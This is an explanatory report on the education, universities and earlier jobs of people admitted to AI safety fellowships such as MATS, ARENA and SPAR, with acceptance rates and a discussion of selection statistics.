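# The degrees, universities and earlier jobs of people admitted to AI safety fellowships

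## What are AI safety fellowships, and what counts as a credential?

AI safety fellowships are short programs that bring newcomers into research on the risks of advanced AI. Most last one to four months. The people admitted, called fellows, either take a course or work on a research project under someone established in the field. Many then look for a permanent job in AI safety. MATS, a nonprofit that runs the best documented of these programs, reports that it has 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Whom the programs admit, and how much a degree or a well-known employer helps applicants, therefore has some effect on who works in the field.

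### Kinds of program

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a mentored research fellowship. Fellows, called "scholars" in earlier MATS reports, spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or occasionally at home. Each joins a stream, a research group led by one or more mentors who choose their own fellows. Most fellows settle on an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at the end. For summer 2027, MATS is offering a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and $24,000 for compute (rented processing power for AI experiments). A year earlier, the stipend was $15,000 and the compute budget was $12,000. About three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

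AI companies also run fellowships. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fellows work for four months on experimental questions. They choose from projects pitched by staff mentors and aim to produce a public result, such as a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week in the United States. MATS currently pays $1,600 a week but also provides housing and meals. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers office, lists five tracks for the round that starts in January 2027, including one on economics and policy.

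ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time course. About 30 people attended its ninth round in London, which lasted four or five weeks in October and November 2026. Participants mostly program in pairs, working through exercises on how language models work internally, on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on testing models for dangerous behaviour. They spend the last week on a small research project. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, accommodation and meals.

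Part-time remote research is the lightest commitment. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can also study or hold a job. *Mentor* (2025), a listing on the Effective Altruism website, describes the work as voluntary.

A place in one of these programs can serve as a credential for another. ARENA lists MATS fellows among its alumni, and MATS advises would-be applicants to try SPAR or ARENA first.

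### How admission works

Applicants usually submit a form and a CV, take a screening test, and then do a work test or an interview. At the research fellowships, a mentor makes the final choice. ARENA has no mentors, so it uses only a form, a coding assessment and a video interview. At SPAR, people apply to particular projects, whose mentors often want a specific skill such as economics or a certain programming language. SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications.

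The winter 2027 round at MATS shows the full sequence:

1. Applicants describe their background, write short answers, name two referees and sit a 20-minute reasoning test.
2. Those who advance on the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, take one or two standard assessments of research judgment and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Applicants then rank the streams they want to join. On every other track, people who pass the first stage go straight to choosing streams.
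3. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often set interviews or work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants'.

Earlier MATS rounds worked differently. In summer 2025, applicants filled in a general form and then applied to individual mentors, who reviewed them independently. Screening was patchy in the early years. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS hired CodeSignal to run a timed programming test, but the budget covered only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application by hand to decide who would take it.

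MATS introduced central review with the summer 2026 cohort. A language model graded applicants' materials, and on the empirical track, a composite score combining ratings of research, technical and soft skills largely determined which applications mentors saw. The fullest account of this process is the 10 May 2026 MATS selection analysis, an unsigned study of applications to cohorts 6.0 to 10.0 (summer 2024 to summer 2026), hosted outside MATS's own site.

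Acceptance rates vary widely between mentors. In winter 2023–24 they ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and the summer before, one mentor judged no application good enough and accepted nobody. An average for the whole program therefore combines many separate decisions made to different standards.

### Credentials and work tests

A credential is a mark of standing that an applicant earned before applying. Five kinds recur in the programs' records, and each gives different information about the applicant.

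Degree level is the easiest credential to count: none, bachelor's, master's or doctorate. The university's name is a separate credential, since two people with the same degree may have attended universities with very different reputations. An employer's name is a similar credential for people who have left university, and it shows that somebody else chose to hire them. Publications are unusual because a reviewer can read the work and judge it, though in a fast first pass they may only note that a paper exists and where it appeared.

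References from people in the field are the least visible of the five. MATS contacts referees for only some of the applicants who pass the first stage, and it sends the referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. A reference can convey things a CV can't, for example how someone behaves when an experiment fails. But even a very able engineer cannot easily supply one without having worked near an AI safety researcher.

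Programs differ in whether they ask for credentials. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they don't need a PhD or published papers. Its separate Residency asks for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers. The Residency took applications until 22 November 2026 and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

A work test is a task that resembles the job, done as part of the application. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that his favourite kind of evaluation is a problem written by the mentor, because it comes as close as possible to the actual research. In one stream, applicants spend ten hours investigating a model's inner workings, with AI tools allowed, and present what they find. The CodeSignal test resembles the job less, since it measures general programming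 ability.

A work test differs from a credential because it produces new evidence on a task that several applicants attempt, so the assessor can compare their results directly. A degree or an employer's name reflects an earlier judgment that another institution made for its own purposes. Background still matters, since someone with three years of doctoral research has had more practice at the task, and someone with a demanding job will find it harder to spare ten unpaid hours. But a strong applicant with no famous names on their CV can show their ability, provided their application gets as far as the test.

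### Falling acceptance rates

That condition has become more important as competition has increased. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and about one in 23 in summer 2025.

| MATS cohort | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | not given | not given | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69, for a training phase | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63, for the research phase | 15% |
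| Summer 2025 | not given | not given | 4.3% of first-stage applicants; about 7% of those who finished every stage |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Only 60 of the 69 people admitted in summer 2023 went on to the research phase, and counting only them would make the rate 13%. The summer 2026 figure is for offers, some of which people may have declined, so it does not show that MATS became easier to enter after 2025. These differences are far too small to explain the long decline in the acceptance rate. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of people accepted grew about 1.8-fold, while the number of applicants grew almost fivefold.

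Mentors can read every application when there are three applicants per place, but when there are twenty, somebody has to narrow the pool first, and the easiest information to use is what's on the application form and CV. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the May 2026 analysis, gives figures for the summer 2026 round. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first stage and 804 reached the mentors. Mentors engaged with 519, a count that includes everyone invited to a work test or interview. They ranked 189, meaning that at least one stream put the person on its list of wanted applicants, and 126 got offers. Nearly two thirds of applicants had left the process before mentors reviewed them, and fewer than a quarter had a chance to show a mentor what they could do on a task. If credentials influence the early cuts, a fair work test later can't help the applicants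 who were cut before reaching it.

### Applicants, fellows and survey respondents

Statements about "people in AI safety fellowships" can refer to different groups. The applicant pool is everyone who completed an application to a given cohort. The admitted cohort is everyone who was offered a place and took it. Alumni survey respondents are only some of the admitted cohort.

The most common mistake comes from confusing the applicant pool with the admitted cohort. The selection ratio is a group's share of the admitted cohort divided by its share of the applicant pool. Suppose 15% of a cohort hold PhDs. If 15% of applicants did too, the ratio is 1, and people with PhDs were admitted at the same rate as everyone else. If only 5% of applicants did, the ratio is 3, and they were admitted at a higher rate. Even a ratio of 3 wouldn't show whether selectors valued the degree itself or the greater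 research experience that people with PhDs tend to have.

MATS ran a voluntary alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 that had 123 respondents, while it counted 446 past and present fellows around the end of that year. According to the May 2026 analysis, the respondents lean towards engaged and successful alumni, so their results should be treated as an upper bound. The survey may still show differences between groups of alumni, but only if people who did badly were equally unlikely to reply whatever their background.

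### Two ways of counting degrees

Fellows' degrees can defensibly be counted in two ways. Counting only degrees held puts a doctoral student at master's or bachelor's level, while including degrees in progress puts the same student at doctoral level. Rocket and colleagues report that among 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort, 10% had a PhD and 28% had one or were studying for one.

Whether current doctoral students are counted along with PhD holders can determine whether the share appears to rise or fall. Between the summer 2023 cohort and the following winter's, the share of fellows holding a PhD fell from 13% to 10%, while the share holding or pursuing one rose from 23% to 28%. Each cohort had about 60 fellows, so these changes amount to a few people and are too small to call trends.

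Applicant figures need the same care. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the doctoral share rises from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in 9.0, then drops to 8% in 10.0. But the percentages for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75, compared with 98 to 101 for the earlier cohorts, so about a quarter of its applicants have no education level shown. A change in how MATS recorded education could well explain the drop. MATS also writes in the accompanying text that the bachelor's share has grown, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%.

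### AUC, correlation and variance explained

Three statistics recur in the evidence on selection, and the CodeSignal test illustrates two of them.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every admitted applicant scored higher than every rejected one. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, CodeSignal scores have an AUC for admission between 0.70 and 0.78 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. At the top of that range, the admitted applicant had the better score in roughly 78 of every 100 such pairs.

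The correlation between CodeSignal scores and mentor ratings of fellows' work during the program was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the same three cohorts. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relation. Each figure is based on 57 to 71 fellows, and chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction in groups that small.

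Variance explained is the share of the differences between people's results that a set of predictors accounts for. With one predictor and a straight-line relation, it equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance. In the May 2026 analysis, all the measures taken from the application together explained 8% of the variance in mentor ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The analysis's written summary gives the maximum as about 25%, but the figures for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 are higher.

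## What degrees and earlier jobs do MATS fellows have?

Between 10% and 15% of MATS fellows have a PhD when they start, and between one in eight and one in five have not finished a bachelor's degree. Most of the others have a bachelor's or a master's, and many are still studying. The data are thin. MATS has published full breakdowns for the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts, of about 60 people each. The later figures are round numbers that Ryan Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, when cohorts had grown to about 100.

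### Published figures by cohort

The table keeps the two ways of counting degrees apart. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Cohort | Fellows | By degree held | With students at their current level | Still studying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 13% PhD; 88% at least a bachelor's | 37% bachelor's or below; 40% master's; 23% PhD | 30% | MATS, retrospective |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10% PhD; 17% master's as highest level | 3% no college; 38% bachelor's; 30% master's; 28% PhD | 48% | MATS, retrospective |
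| Summer 2024 | about 90 | — | — | — | MATS, alumni page |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | — | — | — | MATS, cohort page |
| Not named (January 2026) | — | about 15% PhD; about 20% no bachelor's | — | — | Kidd, in The Cognitive Revolution |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | — | — | — | MATS, cohort page |
| Winter 2024–25, winter 2026, autumn 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |

Kidd also said that the median fellow is 27. The oldest member of a recent cohort was between 55 and 60, and MATS does not accept anyone under 18. People usually finish a first degree several years before they turn 27, so at least half of fellows are old enough to have held a job for a while or done much of a doctorate.

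Two other sets of figures can't fill the gaps because they describe different groups. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a split of 40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% PhD, but this comes from a survey of alumni. The May 2026 analysis includes a MATS table of education levels for every cohort from summer 2024 to summer 2026, but the table covers applicants. It does show that MATS collects this information.

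### Working through the winter 2023–24 figures

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 18% of fellows, or about 11 people, were doctoral students, since 28% were at doctoral level and 10% already had a PhD. About 13% were master's students, since 30% were at master's level and 17% had finished a master's and gone no further. Students of all kinds made up 48% of the cohort, which leaves about 17% who were undergraduates.

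This arithmetic assumes that each fellow fell into exactly one category. MATS confirms this for summer 2023, when it asked fellows for their highest level of education, and the winter figures are consistent with it. The breakdown below makes the same assumption for both cohorts. Its first two rows make up the doctoral level and the next two the master's level.

| Fellows who had... | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
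|---|---|---|
| finished a PhD | 13% | 10% |
| started a PhD | 10% | 18% |
| finished a master's and not started a PhD | 30% | 17% |
| started a master's | 10% | 13% |
| finished a bachelor's and stopped there | 25% | 21% |
| started a bachelor's | 10% | 17% |
| no degree and were not studying | 2% | 3% |

If students are counted at their current level of study, 58% of the winter cohort were at master's level or above. But most fellows had completed a bachelor's degree or less. Only 27% certainly had a master's or a PhD, and that share would rise only to 45% if every doctoral student already had a master's.

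Both descriptions are accurate. Fellows' current level is probably the better guide to how much research training they have had, since someone in the fourth year of a doctorate has no PhD yet but may have more research experience than a recent master's graduate. Degrees held are a better guide to whether MATS requires a finished qualification, and by that count it clearly does not.

### Which trends survive a consistent count?

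The share of fellows with PhDs appears to have stayed roughly flat. When all three cohorts are counted by degree held, Kidd's 15% is close to the figures for both earlier cohorts. Mixing the two methods can create false trends, in which the share seems to double from 13% in summer 2023 to 28% the following winter, then fall by about half to 15% by 2026.

The share of fellows without a bachelor's degree may have risen. It was 12% in summer 2023 and about 20% the next winter, and Kidd also put it at about 20%. But the increase from 12% to 20% is only five or six people, and Kidd was quoting round figures from memory in conversation. He first called this group undergraduates, then added that some might never have applied to university.

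The share of fellows who were still studying changed more, rising from 30% to 48%. Two groups of about 60 drawn from the same population would differ by more than 17 percentage points only about one time in twenty, so this gap is slightly bigger than chance would usually produce. The time of year would also normally have the opposite effect, since students find a summer program easier to attend. But the breakdown has seven or eight shares to compare, so one gap of this size is not very surprising.

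If the rise in students was real, two changes MATS made between the cohorts could explain it. Of the 23 mentors listed for the winter, 16 were new to the program. MATS also lowered the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which should matter more to someone giving up an engineer's salary than to a student.

The evidence that the stipend made a difference is weak. MATS had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off, and the alumni it had surveyed would have come for $13.50 an hour on average. MATS pointed out that the survey could not include people who had stayed away because the pay was too low. The lower rate also let MATS admit about 18 more people than it could have afforded at the old rate, but there is no record of whether the extra fellows were more often students. The table has no later figures for students, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

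### Fields of study

MATS describes its fellows' fields but doesn't give the number of fellows in each. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) wrote that the median fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and that only 10% of fellows were undergraduates. He added that mentors generally picked technically able people who were already involved in AI, and he called the rest outliers.

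Kidd wrote in May 2023, shortly before the summer cohort started, and his account only partly fits that cohort. The median fellow was indeed at master's level, and about 10% were undergraduates, but only 20% were enrolled in a master's or doctoral program. The largest group, at 30%, had finished a master's and were not studying for a PhD.

Kidd wrote the post partly to answer critics, who had argued that programs like MATS draw people into AI who would otherwise have stayed out, and that some of them go on to make AI more powerful instead of safer. He replied that most fellows would have ended up working in AI anyway. That reply is stronger if fellows already have degrees in machine learning and related fields, so he had a reason to stress the typical case over the exceptions. He gave no numbers by field that would let a reader check.

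MATS's post for prospective summer 2026 applicants says that many successful fellows come from maths, physics, policy research, security studies or other analytical fields, and that experience in machine learning helps but isn't required (MATS, 2026). This is broader than the 2023 description, which doesn't mention policy research or security studies. The additions fit the growth of governance work in the program, but neither list gives percentages, so they don't show how much the mix of fellows' backgrounds changed. The 2026 post also says that about half of fellows are international.

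MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone with research experience "generally at a postgraduate level", or with experience in policy research or a background suited to AI governance. A person can meet this description without a postgraduate degree. For the winter 2023–24 round, MATS told applicants that some mentors would accept engineering experience in place of research experience. It also encouraged people who didn't meet the description to apply.

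MATS said in 2023 that postdocs usually made up about 10% of its fellows and that it wanted more of them. Both retrospectives from that period also mention plans to reach more experienced researchers and engineers. The PhD share in Kidd's 2026 figures is at most slightly higher than it was then, so any effect of outreach to senior academics on fellows' degrees has been small.

### Earlier jobs

The best published evidence on fellows' jobs is indirect. In both 2023 retrospectives, MATS reported what fellows expected to be doing if they had not joined the program.

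In summer 2023, 50% of MATS fellows said they might have done independent research if they had not joined the program, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Fellows could choose several answers. The following winter, 24% expected to do alignment research without a mentor, 21% to work at a technology company on something other than alignment, 13% to do alignment research with a mentor, and 13% to take classes. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

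The share of fellows from technology companies did not necessarily halve between the two cohorts, because the surveys measured it differently. The winter survey told fellows to pick the single most likely category, according to the instruction MATS quotes from the questionnaire, although MATS also writes in its summary of the results that fellows could give several answers. If only one answer was allowed, someone torn between a software job and independent research would count once in the winter survey but could have counted twice in the summer one. The winter category was also narrower because it excluded alignment jobs at technology companies.

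Even a consistent survey of this kind would be an imperfect guide to people's earlier jobs. An engineer who had already resigned to do independent research would appear under research, and a student with a summer internship lined up would appear under technology companies. Fellows' written answers were mixed, including ordinary software development, machine-learning engineering and a thesis in pure mathematics. The results still suggest that a sizeable minority of fellows, probably at least a fifth of the winter cohort, had a realistic route into a technology job.

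Fellows with access to mentored research elsewhere were mostly students. Thirteen summer fellows expected that they would have done mentored research without MATS, and ten of them were students. Eight winter fellows expected the same, including four undergraduates and three graduate students. Most fellows who had left university did not expect to have a supervisor without MATS.

MATS's current advice to applicants lists fellows' backgrounds. Industry fellows range from early-career engineers to senior researchers and technical leads. Others are undergraduates, doctoral students or recent PhDs, and some work in governance or policy, including senior policymakers moving into technical work. The list names no employers and gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how common each background is.

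### Universities

No MATS retrospective or cohort page breaks fellows down by university. Kidd has written that he likes the idea of publishing application statistics, which he suggested might help rejected applicants feel better. He has also written that he does not think AI safety research requires a PhD, and that the field's small size has produced "a highly elite set of programs and job market". A breakdown by university would help show whether "elite" describes fellows' abilities, their universities or both.

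MATS's website has public pages about individual alumni, with details such as their cohort, mentor and research topic. Someone could count any universities mentioned in these pages or linked biographies, without profiling anyone, to see which appear most often and whether they cluster in particular streams.

The first difficulty would be missing information. Suppose that 60 out of 100 pages name a university, and 18 of those name one of ten famous ones. That is 30% of the pages that name a university, but the share for all 100 people could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on where the other 40 studied. The omissions are also unlikely to be random, because people tend to mention a well-known university and leave out an obscure one.

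A second difficulty is that a biography written two years after the program may list a doctorate the person began afterwards, perhaps with help from a MATS mentor's reference. Counting it would treat a possible result of the fellowship as a credential the person had when they applied. It is also unclear which university to count for people with several degrees, and the choice could matter a lot for someone who moved from a little-known university to a famous one.

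Even a complete and accurate count would describe only the people MATS admitted. Alumni pages contain nothing about rejected applicants, so readers can't use them to calculate an acceptance rate. Nor can readers tell from them whether MATS prefers applicants from famous universities or people at those universities are more likely to hear about the program. Word of mouth could easily cause that difference in awareness. In 2023, Kidd wrote that MATS advertised mainly through personal contacts, AI safety chat groups, job boards and two online forums, and that fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

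### How the choice of mentors changes the mix

MATS chooses its mentors first, then selects fellows to fit what those mentors want. In 2023 its executives judged prospective mentors mainly on how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, along with their experience and what trusted experts thought of them. They also considered whether a mentor already had plenty of students through a university, in which case MATS's help would add less. Because money was short, they then decided how many places each mentor would get. An experienced mentor might receive four places before a newer one received any.

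The share of PhDs in a cohort is therefore an average across streams, weighted by how many places each stream has. In an invented cohort of 60, suppose half of the 20 fellows in theory streams have PhDs, compared with 10% of the 40 in engineering streams. That makes 14 fellows with PhDs, or 23%. If ten places moved from theory to engineering and every mentor kept the same standards, the number would drop to ten, or 17%.

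MATS streams call for very different skills. For summer 2026, one mentor working on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of goal-directed systems, described an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. MATS also lists a stream at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that wants people with a strong maths background. Another stream, on controlling untrusted AI systems, calls for solid Python, and one other calls for the mathematics of statistical physics or nonlinear dynamical systems. An autumn 2026 stream covers physical defences against engineered pathogens, for which a biologist or an engineer might be better prepared than a programmer.

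Selection data from summer 2026 support this. The May 2026 analysis found that interpretability streams, which study how models work internally, gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while MATS streams on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Interpretability streams will probably take more people with graduate training, and control and oversight streams more people from industry, though the analysis covered skill scores rather than degrees. Streams also seem to have differed in winter 2023–24, when two mentors accounted for a disproportionate share of the fellows with lower CodeSignal scores.

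MATS's mentors have changed a lot since the two cohorts with full breakdowns. In winter 2023–24, just over half of fellows' final presentations were on interpretability, and MATS said it wanted to make the field less dominant and support more governance mentors. It had 40 mentors by summer 2024, at least four of them in governance, and 57 in summer 2025, chosen from 115 applicants. It planned for 100 in summer 2026. MATS has also described a move from theoretical towards empirical mentors, many of whom care mainly about how well someone can carry out research, usually in machine learning. It gave this as the reason recent fellows spend more time on experiments and less on AI safety strategy than earlier fellows did.

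The 2023 breakdowns are therefore a poor guide to a 2026 cohort. More governance streams should bring in more people from policy jobs, and more empirical streams should bring in more engineers, even if no mentor's view of degrees has changed. Central review could also alter the mix, because a change in the weights of the composite score could affect dozens of streams at once. Figures on fellows' degrees by stream, for cohorts before and after central review began, would distinguish its effect from that of the change in streams.

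## Who gets into the other independent programs?

Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth round in May and June 2026, 12 had a PhD or were studying for one, and only one was working as a software engineer when the course began. In autumn 2024, ten of ARENA's 33 fellows had more than four years' experience as software engineers. At MATS, a change of mentors can alter the mix of fellows. ARENA has no mentors, so the difference between the two groups must come from who applies, how ARENA chooses between them, and who can spare the time.

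ARENA publishes a report on each round, with counts of fellows' degrees and jobs. SPAR and LASR Labs describe the people they admit in more general terms. LASR Labs runs a 13-week research program in London, where teams of three or four write a paper under an experienced researcher.

### Published figures

Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, an overview of its programs, gives 309 as the size of the autumn 2025 cohort. The table compares these numbers with ARENA's. It counts current students at the level they are studying for, except possibly in ARENA's fourth round. Dashes mark missing figures.

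| Program and round | Applications | Fellows | Doctoral level | Master's level | Bachelor's level | Experience as a software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | 6,000 | over 500 expected | — | — | — | — |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 12 (46%) | 8 (31%) | 6 (23%) | 4 with over a year |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 7 (24%) | 12 (41%) | 9 (31%) | 7 with over a year |
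| SPAR, autumn 2025 | — | 309 | — | — | — | — |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 7 (26%) | — | — | 6 with over a year |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 11 (39%) | — | — | 5 with over a year |
| ARENA 4.0, September–October 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 13% | 34% | 55% | 10 with over four years |
| LASR Labs | — | — | — | — | — | — |

ARENA surveyed every fellow at the start and end of both 2026 rounds, so its figures avoid the problem with MATS's alumni survey, which many people didn't answer. They contain small errors, though. For the seventh round, the degree levels add up to 28 people and the occupations to 30, when both should add up to 29. For the eighth round, ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher number fits better, because eight of the people ARENA selected couldn't come and 27 started, one of whom left partway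 through.

Grouping doctoral students with PhD holders also makes the eighth cohort seem more senior than it was. Eight fellows were still doctoral students, so at most four (15%) had finished a PhD. Kidd gave the same percentage for MATS.

The 2024 figures are harder to compare with the rest. ARENA lists a PhD as the highest degree of 13% of fellows, or about four people, but describes them in one place as having a PhD-level qualification and in another as having a PhD or working towards one. If it counted only finished PhDs, some doctoral students are listed as master's or bachelor's graduates, and part of the rise from four to 11 in the next round comes from a change in counting.

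### Is ARENA becoming more academic?

ARENA called its eighth cohort its most academically senior yet, but the doctoral share has not risen steadily. Over the four rounds from spring 2025, it was 39%, 26%, 24% and 46%. The latest jump could be due to chance, since two groups of this size drawn from the same population would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

The time of year may also affect who attends. The two cohorts with the most people at doctoral level both met between late April and late June, when many undergraduates and master's students have exams. Doctoral students can usually arrange their own time. Spring also suits people who are about to start a new job or a doctorate. At the end of the spring 2025 cohort, eight fellows had confirmed offers of full-time work in AI safety starting within four months, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students. ARENA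 says most of them already had the offers when they arrived.

About 40% of fellows were students in each of the last three rounds, but the mix shifted towards doctoral students. The number of undergraduates and master's students fell from seven in autumn 2025 to six in January 2026 and two that summer. The number of doctoral students rose from four to seven and then eight, although the first two counts include people who had just finished.

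ARENA explains the 2025 figures differently. It says that it didn't set out to admit more people with doctorates in spring 2025, and that the increase may have come from favouring applicants who had engaged substantially with technical AI safety. This is plausible, since eight of the 28 fellows in that cohort were already alignment researchers. But ARENA also says that it deliberately chose more experienced people for that round, and experienced people are more likely to have doctorates. In the following round, the doctoral share fell even though ARENA again favoured engagement with AI safety. ARENA also cited this preference as a reason why applicants needn't see a lack of academic seniority as a barrier.

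ARENA's ninth round, in October and November 2026, will be a rough test of why the doctoral share rose. The share should fall back towards a quarter if the calendar is the main cause, or stay closer to a half if ARENA now attracts or prefers more academics.

### Where did the software engineers go?

Engineers made up a smaller share of ARENA's participants than its descriptions suggest. In its report on the eighth round, ARENA says earlier cohorts were weighted towards mid-career engineers who wanted to move into AI safety, but people with over a year of professional software experience made up only 18% to 24% of the three cohorts before the eighth. In 2024, the ten engineers with over four years' experience were less than a third of the group, though others may have had shorter careers in software.

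Counting people by their current job exaggerates the recent decline in software engineers. Between the January and summer rounds of 2026, their number fell from seven to one by current job, but only from seven to four by experience. At least three of the four experienced engineers must therefore have been doing something else when the summer round began. Some may have been among the eight fellows whom ARENA lists under AI safety work or fellowships, a group that includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another program.

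An engineer who leaves a job, completes one AI safety program and then joins ARENA will appear in the figures as someone from AI safety. As more people take several programs in a row, their occupation on arrival will be a poorer guide to their earlier careers. For the 2024 round, ARENA staff used CVs to work out which fellows were doing alignment research full-time, and warned that this might have introduced mistakes. ARENA could also use CVs to record each fellow's last job outside AI safety.

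### Who can take the time?

ARENA lasts up to five weeks and pays no stipend. A doctoral student can often fit it around a funded degree, but an employed engineer has to get leave or resign.

In 2024 several fellows told ARENA that they had too little notice to take five weeks off work easily, and ARENA concluded that it had probably missed some talented people. From the next round it gave about six weeks' notice. Engineers did not become more common, and the spring 2025 cohort had only five with over a year's experience. The longer notice may have helped some of them, but if so, other changes outweighed it.

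About a quarter of the applicants ARENA selected for its seventh and eighth rounds were unable to attend (nine of 34 and eight of 35). ARENA attributes this to various personal circumstances and doesn't say what jobs or degrees these people had. If most of them were employed, ARENA may be offering places to more engineers than its cohorts suggest.

LASR Labs requires a bigger commitment because it lasts thirteen weeks, which is too long for most people to take as holiday. Someone with a job would normally have to leave it or arrange a sabbatical. For the round that starts in January 2027, LASR Labs pays £15,000 towards living costs in London and provides food and flights. The payment makes the program more realistic for people without savings, but it replaces only part of an experienced engineer's salary.

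SPAR avoids most of these obstacles because it is remote and part-time. It can run during the university term, as it did from February to May 2026. Working remotely also draws people from more countries. SPAR's autumn 2025 cohort came from 55 countries, according to Kairos, while the 26 people in ARENA's eighth round came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. Some of that difference is because SPAR's cohort was more than ten times as large.

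Part-time programs can be as useful to people with jobs as to students. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a 14-week part-time course, was designed for both. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* argues that full-time programs abroad exclude many skilled engineers and researchers who can't leave their work or families for months. A breakdown of SPAR's fellows by occupation would show whether students or professionals make more use of the flexibility.

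The obstacle may also be getting smaller for some people. Kairos has noticed many more people taking risks to enter AI safety, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain, but it gives no numbers.

### Are the open programs still open?

SPAR has the most open stated requirements of the three programs. It accepts people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. SPAR says it doesn't require research experience and that many of its fellows, whom it calls mentees, have none. It also says mentors have accepted many people who didn't fully match a project's criteria.

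SPAR reports that in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Each mentor judges applications separately, so every extra application is another chance. But the chance per application seems to have been lower for people who applied to more projects. If the decisions were independent, it was roughly 9% for someone with one or two applications and 5% for someone with eight. People who apply to more projects may be including some that suit them less well.

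Competition has since become much tougher. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. If each application came from a different person, 500 places would mean an acceptance rate of about 8%, lower than even the rate for people who applied to only one or two projects in autumn 2025. Kairos doesn't say whether it counts people or applications to individual projects, but people seems more likely. At the acceptance rates SPAR published for autumn 2025, a cohort of 309 would have come from roughly 900 to 2,400 applicants, so it is plausible that 2,400 people applied in the following round.

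ARENA made offers to about 9% of applicants in spring 2025, 11% that autumn and 9% in the next round. In summer 2026 the rate fell to 6%, or 5% if the lower count of offers is correct. MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants for the same summer. On these figures, ARENA is now about as hard to get into as MATS, although many of ARENA's applicants may be at an earlier stage.

A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard. Kairos says that many of SPAR's additional applications seem weaker, and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly than the total. It has responded by automating much of its screening. Kairos doesn't describe what the automated screening measures, so it's unclear whether the change helps people with few credentials.

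### Do the cohorts match the stated criteria?

Since at least spring 2025, ARENA has used the same two main criteria: how likely applicants are to work on AI safety instead of general AI development, and how much technical aptitude they have, especially in programming. Neither requires a degree. In autumn 2025, ARENA noticed that undergraduates were doing exceptionally well in selection and took four, compared with one in the previous round. Fellows' ages ranged from 18 to 53. The coding test that year resembled the puzzles on Leetcode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and an able student can do well on these without work experience.

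The second criterion fits the eighth cohort less clearly. On arrival, fellows rated their skill with PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, at 4.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 to 5.1 in the three previous cohorts. Their average rating for the basics of neural networks was also the lowest of the four cohorts, at 5.7 compared with 6.2 to 6.8.

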